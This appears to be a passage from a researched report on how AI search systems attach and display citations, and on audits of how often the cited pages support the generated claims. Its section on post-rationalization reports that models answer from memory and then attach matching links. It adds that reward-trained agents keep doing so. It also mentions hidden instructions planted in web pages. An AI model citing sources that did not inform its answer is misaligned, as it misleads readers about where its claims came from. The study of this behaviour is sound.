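Finally, the search engine displays the text and its sources. In a ranked list, each page has its own title, address and extract. When Grossman and colleagues collected their data in December 2025, an AI Overview showed three sources and put the rest behind a "Show all" button and small link icons. Xu and colleagues counted a median of eight citations per overview, so with that layout, a reader would typically have to click to see the other five. Longer overviews also hid part of their text, and the automated browser had to click "Show more" to reveal the rest.

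Some answers have had no sources. In the data from Aral and colleagues, half of the Covid answers displayed references or citations, compared with 92 percent of the others. Every overview in the crawl from spring 2026 had at least one source.

Google has since changed the layout. In *5 new ways to explore the web with generative AI in Search*, Budaraju (2026) announced new ways of displaying links in May, about two weeks after the crawl ended. According to Search Engine Journal's *Google Adds More Links & Link Context To AI Search*, the changes include more links beside the text they support and, on desktop computers, previews of linked pages. This should make it easier to see which page goes with the advice about mowing, but the links don't show which searches the system ran or which pages it passed over.

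### Asking the same question twice

Someone who repeats the lawn search tomorrow will probably get an answer again, but with different wording and a different set of cited pages. Many queries in the crawl trended on more than one day, which let Xu and colleagues compare 17,867 pairs of searches for the same query. In 95.9 percent of pairs, an AI Overview appeared in both searches or in neither. When both had one, the wording was identical in only 0.06 percent of cases, and the set of cited pages was identical in only 0.24 percent.

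To measure partial overlap, they divided the number of pages that both answers cited by the number that either cited. The average was 0.157. If each answer cited eight pages, about two of those pages would be the same.

Some of this change is desirable because the news changes daily. Grossman and colleagues removed that factor by running 100 queries twice at the same moment. By the same measure, the overlap was 0.66 for AI Overviews and 0.78 for ordinary links, so ranked lists also vary, but less. Kirsten and colleagues compared results two months apart and found an overlap of 18 percent for AI Overviews and 45 percent for ordinary links.

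Small changes in wording made AI Overviews even less stable. Grossman and colleagues edited 200 queries without changing their meaning, for example by turning "what is" into "what's" or adding a question mark. Compared with running the same query twice, these edits reduced the similarity of sources by 29 percent for AI Overviews and 14 percent for ordinary results, on their measure that gives more weight to the top positions. When the sources changed more, the text usually did too.

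This also happens outside Google's results page. In *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility*, Sielinski (2026) sent the same shopping questions to Perplexity, OpenAI's SearchGPT and Gemini, both daily and every ten minutes. The cited sources kept changing although the pages themselves had hardly changed. For running gear on SearchGPT, Tom's Guide received about 9.5 percent of citations and Runner's World 6 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. Sielinski works for IQRush, a company that measures AI visibility, and so has a stake in the problem, but the other studies support the same conclusion.

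Different sources can still give the same advice. Kirsten and colleagues found that the range of topics in the answers barely changed over the two months of their study. A gardener can accept changing sources for most purposes, but may not find a useful page again by repeating the question. Two people who discuss "what Google said" may also have read different texts. An explanation of where an answer came from applies only to that answer, so it is of little use later unless the system stores both the answer and the explanation.

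### What users think is happening

Seymour and colleagues asked 20 people recruited from a London university to use Copilot in Microsoft's Edge browser. They looked up the health effects of a cooking ingredient and planned a day out in a city. After each task, the interviewer asked participants why they thought Copilot had included the information and links it did.

Most participants believed that Copilot ran a web search and summarized the results, which is close to how it works and is what its "searching for" messages suggested. They were much less sure how it chose among the results. Nearly everyone said it went by popularity, but some meant a high position in a search engine and others meant the most visited sites, the claims repeated most often or the answers that earlier users had liked. These would give a reader different grounds for trusting the answer. For instance, a claim that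 many sites repeat may have some corroboration, while a site with many visitors may simply be well known.

Many also believed that the same question would get the same answer as long as the sources hadn't changed. The repeated searches show that this is wrong for AI Overviews and several similar systems. Participants were right that wording matters, but they often blamed themselves unfairly for a poor answer, thinking that a better-worded request would have worked.

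Participants' suspicions about money carried over from ordinary search. Some wondered whether websites paid to have Copilot cite them, and many assumed it favored Microsoft's own pages, which they regarded as normal business. Xu and colleagues found no sponsored slots in the 7,583 Google AI Overviews they collected, although most of their queries were not about shopping. But Grossman and colleagues found that AI Overviews cited Google's own sites, including YouTube, more often than the ordinary results did. This doesn't prove deliberate favoritism, but an explanation that mentioned only "relevance" would not address the suspicion.

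Participants said they would check high-stakes answers with a search engine, often the kind they thought Copilot was already using. A second search helps if it leads to pages the answer left out, but agreement between the answer and pages it already used proves little.

The participants were mostly young women at one university who had used other AI assistants before, and they were answering questions about a tool they had just been told to use. People who see an AI Overview while looking up lawn care get no such introduction and may never wonder how it was produced. Even in this study, no participant asked Copilot how it produced its answers.

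### The new questions, step by step

| Step | What a ranked list shows | What a reader might ask about the lawn answer |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding to answer | Links for almost any query | Why did I get an answer, and does that mean Google is confident in it? |
| Query fan-out | Results for the words I typed | Did it look for methods without chemicals? |
| Fetching pages | The candidate pages, in order | Which pages did it find, and which were off limits? |
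| Choosing passages | An extract from every page | Did it leave out a warning, or a page that disagreed? |
| Writing | No new text about lawns | Did the advice on mowing come from a page or from the model's memory? |
| Display | A title, address and extract for each link | Which sources are behind the button? |
| Asking again | Many of the same links | Would I get the same advice tomorrow? |

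## How citations are attached to generated text

A search system can add citations while the language model writes an answer, add them after the model has finished, or collect facts with their sources before the model starts. The links may look identical, but the order affects what can go wrong and what users can infer from a link about where a sentence came from.

The invented Roman answer shows the difference. It reads, "The Romans used water clocks at night, because sundials need daylight. In army camps, soldiers divided the night into four watches." Suppose the system has retrieved three passages:

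- an encyclopedia entry: "The Romans told the time after dark with water clocks."
- a museum page: "A sundial works only in daylight."
- a forum thread: "Soldiers in Roman camps took turns standing guard at night."

None of these mentions four watches, but the model could have learned about them in training.

### Writing the citations along with the text

One method gives the model the question, a numbered list of retrieved passages, and an instruction to put the number of the supporting passage after each statement. The model generates these numbers as part of the answer, and software turns them into links. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) note in *ContextCite* that developers get models to do this through either extra training or a prompt.

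The model therefore predicts the citation number too. It picks a number that is likely to follow the sentence, but nothing ensures that the sentence came from that passage. After the sentence about watches, it might well cite the forum thread, which is about Roman camps at night. A reader who opened the thread would find that it mentions guards but doesn't mention four watches.

Citation numbers can also be placed where they don't help the user. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a question about how long Gabby, a character in *The Choice*, was in a coma. The answer had five citations on the words "novel" and "the choice" but none on "three months", the information the user wanted.

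A model cannot interpret a bare citation number, such as [1], without the passage it refers to. *C²-Cite* (2026) describes a system with a component that captures that context. Removing the component lowered the system's citation score by 25.6 percent and the correctness of its answers by 21.7 percent.

Even with this method, a model may write the text before it adds the citations. Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a Cohere model trained to answer from retrieved documents. With Cohere's own prompt, the model first predicts which passages are relevant and which it should cite, then writes an answer without citations, and then writes one with them.

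### Finding links for a finished answer

Another method adds citations after the answer is written. The system splits the answer into claims, searches for pages on each claim, checks whether any page supports it and attaches the best match. If no page supports a claim, the system can leave it without a link, flag it or delete it.

The Roman answer contains three claims: that the Romans used water clocks at night, that sundials need daylight and that soldiers divided the night into four watches. The system has to change "soldiers" in the last claim to "soldiers in Roman army camps", because otherwise the search may return a page about some other army. With that wording, the search might find a history site that describes the four Roman watches, and the reader would then get a good link to a page that the model had never received.

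Wallat and colleagues consider such citations unfaithful by design because they come from a separate search and do not reflect how the model arrived at its answer. The search may find a page that the model did use, but the method does not ensure this. Because the search looks for pages that agree with the answer, it will also find support for many popular mistakes.

Google's Gemini app has a version of this method that users start themselves. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (Law, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the app's "Double-check response" option, which highlights accurate claims in green and dubious ones in red, and lets users click a claim to see the sources. This improves on simply adding links because users can tell a claim that failed the check from one that nobody checked.

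### Collecting the facts first

The system can instead choose its sources before it writes. It extracts short facts relevant to the question from the retrieved passages and labels each one with its source passage. It then selects which facts to use, and the model writes the answer from those alone, with the labels becoming links. *Trust Me on This* (Łajewska and Balog, 2026) used GINGER, a system that builds its answers from "information nuggets" extracted from retrieved documents.

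Such a system could extract the facts about water clocks, sundials and guard duty from the three Roman passages. It would have no fact about four watches, so it would have to omit that sentence or search again.

Errors can still occur when extraction separates a fact from its qualification or when writing adds a connection that no source contains. Some added connections may be harmful, though the one in the Roman answer is not. There, the word "because" joins a fact from the encyclopedia to one from the museum, but neither passage gives the lack of daylight as the Romans' reason for using water clocks.

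| Method | Links for the water-clock sentence | What happens to the sentence about watches |
|---|---|---|
| Citations written with the text | Encyclopedia entry and museum page | It gets a link to the forum thread, which doesn't support it |
| Links found afterward | Encyclopedia entry and museum page | It gets a link to a history site that supports it but that the model never received |
| Facts collected first | Encyclopedia entry and museum page | The system leaves it out or searches again |

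A system may also combine methods. GINGER works from extracted facts, but Łajewska and Balog added a module that ran afterward to link individual statements to passages. For their experiment, they also had a model write some answers from its training alone, and the explanation shown with these described the response as having "no traceable origin". Search engines could label a sentence like the one about watches in the same way.

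### Checking whether a passage supports a claim

Systems that add citations after the text is written need an automatic way to decide whether a page supports a claim, and researchers need one to grade citations in bulk. Both often use a natural language inference model, which estimates whether a passage P entails a claim C, meaning that someone who accepts P should also accept C. The model outputs a score s(P, C), here between 0 and 1. The system accepts the citation if the score reaches a threshold t that its designers chose.

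Take the claim "Roman soldiers divided the night into four watches". The scores in this table are invented.

| Passage | Score | Accepted at t = 0.5? | Accepted at t = 0.9? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The Roman army split the night into four watches." | 0.98 | Yes | Yes |
| "Each of the four night watches lasted about three hours." | 0.70 | Yes | No |
| "Soldiers in Roman camps took turns standing guard at night." | 0.15 | No | No |

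The middle passage doesn't name the Romans, although the rest of its page may make it obvious that the passage is about them. A low threshold accepts the passage but will sometimes also accept a page about another army, while a high threshold rejects it and leaves some well-supported claims without links. No threshold avoids both errors, so the right choice depends on whether a missing link or a misleading one does more harm.

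Citations for a whole answer can be scored on citation precision, the share of citations that support their statements, and citation recall, the share of statements that have a supporting citation. When the model writes the citations along with the Roman answer, two of the three citations support their statements and two of the three statements have a supporting citation, so precision and recall are both two-thirds.

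Wallat and colleagues point out that trivial citations can distort this kind of score. If the model attached three links to the word "Romans", each to a page about Romans, precision would rise to five-sixths, even though the sentence about watches would still have the wrong link.

Automatic checkers also differ in how well they match human judgment. In tests reported in *CiteEval* (2025), a new checker based on GPT-4o agreed with human raters substantially better than earlier ones. Part of its advantage came from a first step that determines whether a statement should count in the evaluation. Without this step, its agreement with raters dropped substantially. The checker scored 0.957 out of 1 on this step, using a measure that penalizes both misses and false alarms.

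An entailment check only compares a claim with the text of the cited page, so a false claim can pass if the page says the same thing. The satirical post that named Jake Paul as the winner would presumably have passed as support for the AI Overview's false statement. Someone still has to judge whether the page is reliable.

### How much text a link covers

The result of checking a citation also depends on how much text each link has to support. If the Roman answer has only three links, all at the end, the reader has to work out which page goes with which statement, and one good page can make the whole answer look well sourced.

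A link after each sentence narrows this down, but the water-clock sentence makes two claims, and the encyclopedia entry alone doesn't fully support it because the entry doesn't mention sundials. A link after each clause solves this problem, but it may open a long page on ancient timekeeping, where the reader has to find the relevant line. A link that highlights the supporting passage saves that work, though it may also encourage the reader to skip the surrounding text, which may contain a qualification.

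Citations can also cover too little text. The cited statements that Wallat and colleagues took from Command R+ averaged two to four tokens (words or parts of words). One example, "Emperor penguin", makes no claim that a page could support, so a checker first has to reconstruct the full statement that the emperor penguin is the biggest penguin in the world.

Precise links are especially useful for numbers. Law and colleagues describe a chatbot that analyzed an online shop's visits and reported that 31.30 percent of users left between putting an item in the cart and starting to check out. In the system they built, hovering over the figure shows the calculation. Of all South African mobile users, 67.3 percent put something in the cart and 36 percent reached the checkout, so 31.30 percent is the share of all these users who left in between. Among those who had put something in the cart, the share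 who left is about 46.5 percent. A link to the full dataset would have supported the number but wouldn't have prevented readers from confusing the two shares.

### What Google says about its links

*Attribution and Factuality in Search Generative AI Features* describes how Google chooses pages to link to and how it checks that responses and links are accurate. In November, *Google Explains How Links Are Selected & Shown In AI Overviews* (Schwartz, 2026) reproduced Google's description of the selection process.

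For an AI Overview, Google's systems first check that the ranked results are relevant to the query, then give the model snippets from these pages to base the overview on. Google may also run related searches, called query fan-out, to find more pages. The model writes the response from the results and "then cites and links to the pages that support the information", a step Google calls corroboration. Finally, the systems choose which supporting links to show and how.

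This description sounds closest to finding links after writing the text, but the model could also produce the text and citations together. Google's guide for site owners also says that its models identify more supporting pages while generating a response. Some links may therefore lead to pages the system found after it began writing.

The model may have used only a snippet of a few lines from an article. A reader who clicks through to check the source gets the whole article, and may find a qualification in the next paragraph that the model did not have.

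Google says it chooses which links to display by balancing relevance and quality signals from Search with a clear layout and a diverse set of sources. It could therefore omit the page that contributed most to an answer and link to one that adds variety instead.

Google uses safeguards besides links. The new page also covers checks before a response appears, ongoing evaluation, and what site owners can do about a wrong attribution. In its 2025 account, Google wrote that it held supporting information to a higher standard for "Your Money or Your Life" queries, where accuracy is critical. It also trained AI Mode by rewarding statements that were likely to be accurate and that the model's inputs supported.

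Under all these descriptions, the linked pages must support the answer but need not be where it came from.

### Support without influence

Support and influence can each occur without the other, which gives four possible cases for the Roman answer:

| | The linked page supports the sentence | The linked page doesn't support it |
|---|---|---|
| **The page influenced the sentence** | The model took the fact about water clocks from the encyclopedia entry and linked it | The model mistook a page about a Greek army's watches for one about the Romans and linked it |
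| **The page had no influence** | The model drew on training for the four watches, and a later search found a page that agrees | The model drew on training for the four watches and linked the thread about guards |

Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful only if the system had retrieved the page and the page both supports the statement and helped cause it. An entailment check tests only whether the page supports the statement. The bottom row of the table illustrates what they call post-rationalization, in which the model answers from memory and then looks for a passage that matches the answer.

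To find out whether Command R+ does this, they gave it questions from Natural Questions, a set of real user queries with answers in Wikipedia, along with five retrieved passages per question. They then added short phrases that the model had cited, such as "Emperor penguin", to the end of other passages and asked again. A bare phrase at the end of an unrelated passage supports nothing, so if the model cited the passage for it, the model had probably just matched the words.

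The new answer contained the same statement in 63 to 70 percent of cases, which allowed a comparison. In those cases, the model cited the altered passage 12 percent of the time when the passage was random, 55 percent when the model had previously cited it for something else, and 57 percent when it was relevant but previously uncited.

Wallat and colleagues summarize this as post-rationalization in up to 57 percent of citations, but the figure covers only cases where they planted a phrase in a relevant passage, so it is not the rate of unfaithfulness among the model's ordinary citations. The relevant passage may also have already supported the statement, and the model might have cited it on a second attempt even without the planted phrase.

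In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) later reran the test with a control and found a lower rate of unfaithful citations, about one in seven on Wikipedia-based questions. They used different models, so the control may not account for the whole difference.

Khan and Bhuyan found that rewarding search agents for correct answers did not also teach them to cite honestly. Three agents trained this way post-rationalized their citations about as often as the model they came from, and one was slightly worse. The result makes sense, because an agent that answers from memory and then adds a plausible link earns the same reward as one that used the page. Google's training for AI Mode also rewards statements that the inputs back up, which could make answers better supported, but a statement can match the inputs and still come from memory.

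### Removing passages to measure influence

Another way to measure influence is to take passages away and see how much less likely the answer becomes. This is an ablation test. Cohen-Wang and colleagues developed a version called ContextCite, which works as follows:

1. Divide the retrieved material into passages. ContextCite usually treats each sentence as one.
2. Keep or remove each passage at random, and repeat this to get many different combinations.
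3. For each combination, calculate how likely the model would be to produce the original answer, word for word. The model does not write a new one.
4. Fit an equation that predicts this likelihood from the passages that remain.

For three passages, the equation is:

log-odds(answer) = b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + w₃v₃

Each v is 1 if the passage was kept and 0 if it was removed. Each w estimates that passage's influence, and b is the value with no passages. The log-odds of a probability p is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). Log-odds are easier to predict by adding up weights because they can take any value, while probabilities have to stay between 0 and 1.

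The table shows the test applied to the water-clock sentence, with invented numbers. The real probability of a whole sentence is normally much smaller, because it is the product of the probabilities of all its words.

| Passages kept | Probability of the sentence | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.02 | −4 |
| Encyclopedia entry | 0.73 | 1 |
| Museum page | 0.12 | −2 |
| Encyclopedia entry and museum page | 0.95 | 3 |
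| All three | 0.95 | 3 |

With no passages, the log-odds are −4, so b = −4. The encyclopedia entry alone raises them to 1, so its weight is 5. The museum page alone raises them to −2, so its weight is 2. Adding the forum thread to the other two changes nothing, so its weight is 0. The equation gives the right value for the encyclopedia entry and museum page together, since −4 + 5 + 2 = 3.

The test can also examine one sentence at a time, taking the text before it as given. Suppose the sentence about watches has a probability of 0.90 whichever passages remain. Then b is about 2.2 and all three weights are 0, which suggests that the model drew on its training. A link to any of these passages, or to a history site found later, would not be faithful.

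Three passages allow eight combinations, and the number doubles with every passage added. ContextCite therefore tests a random sample of combinations and uses a fitting method (LASSO) that pushes most weights to zero, assuming that only a few passages matter to any one statement. In one example, 32 combinations were enough for a text of 98 sentences. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested two language models on question answering and news summaries. With 32 combinations, ContextCite was at least as good as the alternatives at finding the sentences whose removal made the answer less likely. The alternatives included removing one sentence at a time and measuring similarity in meaning.

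### Where the removal test fails

Repeated facts are a problem for this test. Suppose two encyclopedia entries both describe the water clocks, and the log-odds are −4 with neither and 3 with one or both. Removing either entry alone has no effect, so removing one passage at a time would suggest that neither matters. Random removal sometimes drops both, and fitting the equation to all four combinations gives each entry a weight of 3.5. These weights show that the entries matter, but the equation predicts 4.75 with both present, when the true value is 3, because it adds their effects even though the second entry has no effect once the first is present.

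The same fact often appears on many web pages. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) argues that this repetition undermines evaluations that accept only one passage as the correct source, and tests ContextCite on documents that contain repeated facts.

Attribution is even harder when a passage contains a fact that the model could also produce from its training. Suppose the sentence about watches has a probability of 0.90 from training alone and 0.99 with a page that confirms it. The log-odds rise from 2.2 to 4.6, so the page gets a weight of 2.4, although the model would very likely have written the sentence without it. Whether the page was a source depends on how much influence a source must have.

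Recent evidence suggests that removal tests are poor at detecting whether a claim came from a retrieved passage or from the model's memory. *Cited but Unused* (2026) scored each test by the chance that it ranks a claim from a passage above a claim from memory, so guessing would score 0.5. Removing one passage at a time scored between 0.541 and 0.667 across six models, and removing all the retrieved text scored between 0.619 and 0.751. ContextCite scored 0.507 on one of the models.

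This is consistent with ContextCite's earlier success in predicting the effects of removing text, which was the test Cohen-Wang and colleagues used. *Cited but Unused* instead tested whether it could identify where a claim came from. The proposed explanation for the poor scores is that removing a passage takes away support for every possible answer at once, without forcing the model to choose between them.

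A tester could force a model to choose between a page and its memory by changing the page, for example from four watches to five. If the model then writes "five", the page evidently affected the answer. "Four" is harder to interpret because, as Wallat and colleagues acknowledge, a model may use the original page faithfully but fall back on memory once the page has changed.

Removal tests also take a lot of computation. *Tokengeist* (2026), which traces influence through long conversations, reports that each use of ContextCite took 64 runs of the model, while methods based on attention (the weights a model gives to earlier text) needed one. Removal tests require the retrieved passages and the model's probabilities, so a reader cannot run one on an AI Overview. The search company would have to run the test and publish the results.

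### Which property a reader needs

Someone checking a statement or citing it in an essay needs a reliable page that supports it. A pupil can use the history site as evidence for the four watches even if the model never received it. A link found after the answer is written may serve this reader better than a link to a page the model used, because the system can search for the clearest source and isn't limited to the passages it started with.

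Influence matters when the reader wants to know why the system gave a particular answer. A reader of the false report about Jake Paul would need to know that the satirical post had shaped the text, and links to reliable boxing sites would have hidden this. Influence also matters when a page contains hidden instructions to the model. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues planted such instructions, ContextCite ranked them as the most influential text more than 95 percent of the time. Publishers who want credit also need to know which pages influenced an answer, since a page can agree with the answer without having contributed to it.

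Some researchers think readers need faithful citations more generally. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) warns that unfaithful ones could lead people to trust wrong information in law and medicine, and Wallat and colleagues note that in those fields it may be hard to judge whether a complex document supports a claim. A patient who can't follow a clinical study might at least want to know that the answer was based on it. But a model can misread a study it used, so a faithful citation is a poor substitute for having someone competent check the claim.

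Knowing which sentences influenced an answer can make that check easier, however. Cohen-Wang and colleagues had a model judge whether its own answers were correct, giving it either all the retrieved text or only the sentences that had influenced the answer most. It identified its mistakes substantially better when given only the influential sentences. If the sentences that most influenced a claim don't support it, the model has probably misread them.

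## How often the cited pages support the answer

A reader can easily check one citation by opening the page and looking for the statement. Researchers who do this for thousands of statements usually report both citation recall (how many statements have full support) and citation precision (how many citations support their statement).

This invented answer about crabgrass, a lawn weed, has five statements and six citations.

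| Statement | Citations | Citations that support it | Supported? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crabgrass dies each year and regrows from seed. | 2 | 2 | Yes |
| The seeds sprout in spring. | 2 | 1 | Yes |
| Tall grass shades out the seedlings. | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Corn gluten meal stops the seeds from sprouting. | 1 | 0 | No |
| Crabgrass spreads fastest in bare patches. | 0 | 0 | No |

Three of the five statements have support, so recall is 60 percent. Four of the six citations support their statements, so precision is about 67 percent. Auditors report both because if the system kept only one supporting citation, precision would rise to 100 percent while recall would fall to 20 percent. The last two statements could still be true, but they lack support and lower recall equally. The one about corn gluten meal is more likely to mislead, because a reader who sees a link may assume that it backs the claim.

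The measures come from a 2023 audit by Nelson Liu, Tianyi Zhang and Percy Liang, summarized in Stanford HAI's *Generative Search Engines* (2023). They put 1,450 queries to Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat and had crowd workers judge the responses. On average, recall was about 50 percent and precision about 75 percent. The workers found the answers fluent and useful, but the most fluent statements tended to have the least support. The systems did well when they could copy from a page and badly when they had to combine several, so two clumsily joined sentences from different sites were often better supported than smoother text. These results are dated because they describe the first products of this kind.

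### Checking 98,020 claims

The largest check of current AI Overviews is part of the crawl that Xu and colleagues ran in spring 2026. It covers 7,491 of the 7,583 overviews they collected. The other 92 either contained no checkable claims or cited only social media. A language model, Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, split each overview into factual claims and compared each one with the text of all the pages the overview cited.

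A claim therefore passed if any cited page supported it, even if the link beside the sentence led to a different page. This test is more lenient than citation recall, and it cannot measure precision. The model also had instructions to skip advice. From "Mow high, because taller grass shades out new weeds", it would keep the claim about shade but drop the advice to mow high, which is the part a gardener acts on.

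Each claim received one of five labels.

| Label | Meaning | Example | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | A cited page states the claim directly | Ryan Coogler won his first Oscar for the screenplay of *Sinners* | 82,933 | 84.6% |
| Vague | The pages support it only in broader or less exact terms | The 2026 Oscars will end around 10:30 p.m. (a page gives that time for 2025) | 4,271 | 4.4% |
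| Ambiguous | The cited pages disagree | Dan Levy's film *Good Grief* dates from 2024 (another page has 2023) | 1,367 | 1.4% |
| Incorrect | A cited page contradicts the claim | Artemis II orbits the Moon (a page explains that it loops around without entering orbit) | 2,609 | 2.7% |
| Omitted | No cited page mentions it | AXS sells tickets for Coachella 2026 (the pages name other sellers) | 6,840 | 7.0% |

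Xu and colleagues count clear and vague claims as supported (89.0 percent) and the rest as unsupported (11.0 percent). The Oscars example shows that support for a "vague" claim can be weak, since last year's finishing time is only a rough guide to this year's. If only clear claims counted as supported, 15.4 percent would be unsupported.

### How solid the 11 percent is

Two graduate students, one of them the paper's first author, checked the claims the model had extracted from 100 overviews. They found that 24 of the 1,379 claims were faulty and that the model had missed 273 facts, about one in six of those in the overviews. Nobody knows whether the missed facts have more or less support than the extracted claims.

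Two annotators then relabeled 100 of the model's verdicts, 20 for each label, and agreed with 98. In both disagreements, the model had rated the support too highly. This is a good result, but the sample is small. Even if the annotators had agreed with all 20 verdicts for a label, the true error rate for that label could still be about 14 percent. The annotators also worked only from the pages that the model had matched to each claim, so they may have missed support on pages it had failed to match.

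Pages that the crawler could not read are a bigger worry. It skipped social media and video sites, and about 60 percent of the claims labeled incorrect or omitted came from overviews that cited at least one such page. If the skipped pages supported all of those claims, the unsupported share would fall from 11.0 to about 5.3 percent. That assumption is too generous, because support in a Facebook post would not remove a contradiction on another cited page. If the skipped pages supported only the omitted claims, the share would be about 6.7 percent.

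Live information causes a similar problem. An overview may take today's temperature from a weather feed, and the crawler may read the cited weather page hours or days later, after the temperature has changed. In the "Climate" category, which consists largely of forecasts, only 48.2 percent of claims counted as supported. The true unsupported share is therefore probably below 11 percent, unless the model wrongly counted enough other claims as supported to offset these errors.

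Support was highest for health (94.8 percent) and politics (93.7 percent), where mistakes can do the most harm. It was 76.9 percent for jobs and education, or 87.7 percent when live queries such as school closings are excluded. Across the 19 topics, Xu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.313 (p = 0.192) between how often overviews appeared and how well their claims were supported, which is too weak to distinguish from chance with so few topics. This gives users little reason to treat the presence of an overview as a sign of its quality.

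### From single claims to whole answers

The overviews contained about 13 claims each. If each claim independently had an 11 percent chance of lacking support, all 13 claims would be supported in about 22 percent of overviews (0.89¹³). Roughly 78 percent would contain at least one unsupported claim.

In fact, 4,350 overviews, or 58.1 percent, had at least one unsupported claim. This share is lower than expected because unsupported claims cluster in certain overviews. An overview about tomorrow's weather may have a dozen, while one about a famous film may have none. The 4,350 overviews averaged about 2.5 unsupported claims each, and 64 overviews had no supported claims.

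Variation in length also raises the share of overviews that are fully supported. Suppose half of all overviews had 3 claims and half had 23, which still averages 13. With the same 11 percent of claims unsupported, about 70 percent of the short overviews and 7 percent of the long ones would be fully supported. That is 39 percent overall, compared with 22 percent if every overview had 13 claims.

So "one claim in nine" and "most answers" can both accurately describe the same overviews. The rate per claim matters to someone who wants a single date from an overview, while the rate per answer matters to a pupil who copies the whole text into an essay.

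### Whether better sources would help

Xu and colleagues conclude that the quality of the sources and the support for the claims are largely independent, so citing better websites would not necessarily improve support. On their credibility scale from 0 to 1, the pages cited for health, politics and hobbies scored almost the same (0.737, 0.737 and 0.738), while the share of supported claims ranged from 94.8 percent for health to 91.4 percent for hobbies. Science had the most credible sources, at 0.769, and 91.8 percent of its claims were supported. Technology sources scored only 0.629, yet 89.4 percent of the claims were supported, excluding live queries. These topic averages could hide a link between a page's credibility and its support for a claim, but they give no sign of a strong one.

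A model can misread Reuters as easily as it can misread a blog. If Google replaced every blog cited in its AI overviews with a respected newspaper, readers would get better information wherever an overview followed its source, but the share of claims that depart from the source might not change. To reduce that share, Google would have to change how it writes and checks the overviews, for example by deleting any claim that no retrieved page supports.

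### Why a second test of AI Overviews found three times the rate

A few weeks before the crawl, Oumi, a company that sells tools for building AI models, tested the same product at the request of the New York Times. *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026) reports that cited sources supported 67 percent of 4,876 claims. The questions came from SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of more than 4,000 difficult factual questions.

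Two differences probably explain much of the gap. SimpleQA's questions are about obscure facts, while the crawl used trending queries, many of them on subjects that news sites were covering heavily. Oumi also compared the claims only with the passages that Google's links pointed to, not with whole pages. Its result is therefore closer to what readers find if they click a link and read the highlighted lines, while the crawl's is closer to what they would find by reading every cited page in full.

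The two tests give similar results for whole answers. Of Oumi's 1,609 overviews, 39 percent were correct and fully supported, 52 percent were correct but had at least one unsupported claim, and 9 percent were wrong. The total share with an unsupported claim is between 52 and 61 percent, depending on how many of the wrong overviews also had one. The crawl's 58.1 percent falls within that range, although Oumi's overviews had only about three claims each, fewer than the crawl's.

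Google objected that SimpleQA contains errors and, as its spokesperson put it in the Miami Herald's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, "doesn't reflect what people are actually searching". The objection about errors matters for the accuracy score but has little bearing on support, because that part of the test compares the overview with its sources and never uses SimpleQA's answers. The objection that the questions don't reflect real searches applies to both measures.

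Oumi also compared overviews before and after Google moved from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3. On 158 shared questions, correct answers rose from 89 to 94 percent, while overviews that were correct but partly unsupported rose from 37 to 56 percent. The second increase is unlikely to be chance. But Google may have changed which passages its links highlight, and Oumi's method would count that as a loss of support even if the rest of the page still backed the claim.

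### What experts and journalists found in other systems

In *Search Engines in the AI Era* (Venkit, Laban and colleagues, 2025), 21 people with technical expertise tried Perplexity, Copilot or YouChat on questions from their own fields and on debate topics, and compared the results with Google's. All 21 reported citations that did not support the statement, and 18 reported missing citations. These are counts of people rather than citations, so they do not give an error rate. Someone who checks 20 citations has an 88 percent chance of finding at least one bad one even if only a tenth are bad.

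Nineteen of the experts complained of cherry-picking, for example when an answer used only the arguments for one side from a page that gave both. A support check would miss this, because the page does contain each statement. The experts also found listed sources that the answer never used. Perplexity displayed five sources on average and cited 2.6.

Some of the same researchers then turned such complaints into automatic measures in *DeepTRACE* (Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025). They put 303 questions to nine systems and used a language model to judge which listed sources supported which statements. Their "citation accuracy" is the same as citation precision. They left out statements irrelevant to the question and counted a statement as unsupported if none of the listed sources backed it, including sources not cited for that statement.

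For three ordinary search products from You.com, Microsoft and Perplexity, the share of unsupported statements ranged from 23 to 47 percent, and citation accuracy ranged from 40 to 68 percent. Results varied far more among the other six systems, most of which were "deep research" modes that run many searches and write a long report.

| System | Unsupported statements | Citation accuracy |
|---|---|---|
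| GPT-5 deep research | 12.5% | 79.1% |
| Gemini deep research | 53.6% | 50.3% |
| GPT-5 web search | 58.9% | 31.4% |
| YouChat deep research | 74.6% | 72.3% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 90.2% | 62.1% |
| Perplexity deep research | 97.5% | 58.0% |

The extreme values should be treated with caution because the model's ratings of support had a correlation of only 0.62 with human ratings on 100 test cases. Perplexity's two scores are also hard to reconcile. Its reports averaged about 30 statements and six citations, so if 58 percent of the citations were accurate, three or four per report led to a supporting page. Yet hardly any relevant statements had support. Both scores can be right only if nearly all the accurate citations followed statements that the model rated irrelevant, or if a few very unusual reports skewed the averages.

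For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, journalists at 22 public broadcasters rated 2,709 answers to news questions from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found significant sourcing problems in 31 percent of answers and significant accuracy problems in 20 percent. Sourcing problems included claims that the cited page did not support, answers with no sources at all, and made-up links. Finland's Yle described some links as "ceremonial citations", which suggest thorough research but don't support the claims.

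Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72 percent of its answers, against 24 percent for ChatGPT and 15 percent each for Copilot and Perplexity. Gemini accounts for much of the overall figure, which would be 18 percent without it. These results are for the Gemini app and do not carry over to AI Overviews. The broadcasters had also asked the assistants to use their own news sites where possible, which few ordinary users do and which added a possible source of error. Perplexity, for instance, found nothing on a Georgian broadcaster's site about a supposed Nazi salute by Elon Musk and concluded that, according to the broadcaster, he had not made one.

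The answers date from May and June 2025. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) repeated the results more than a year later, by which time the assistants had changed. They were already changing before the test. On the BBC's own questions, the share of answers with any significant problem fell from 51 percent in an earlier round to 37 percent in this one.

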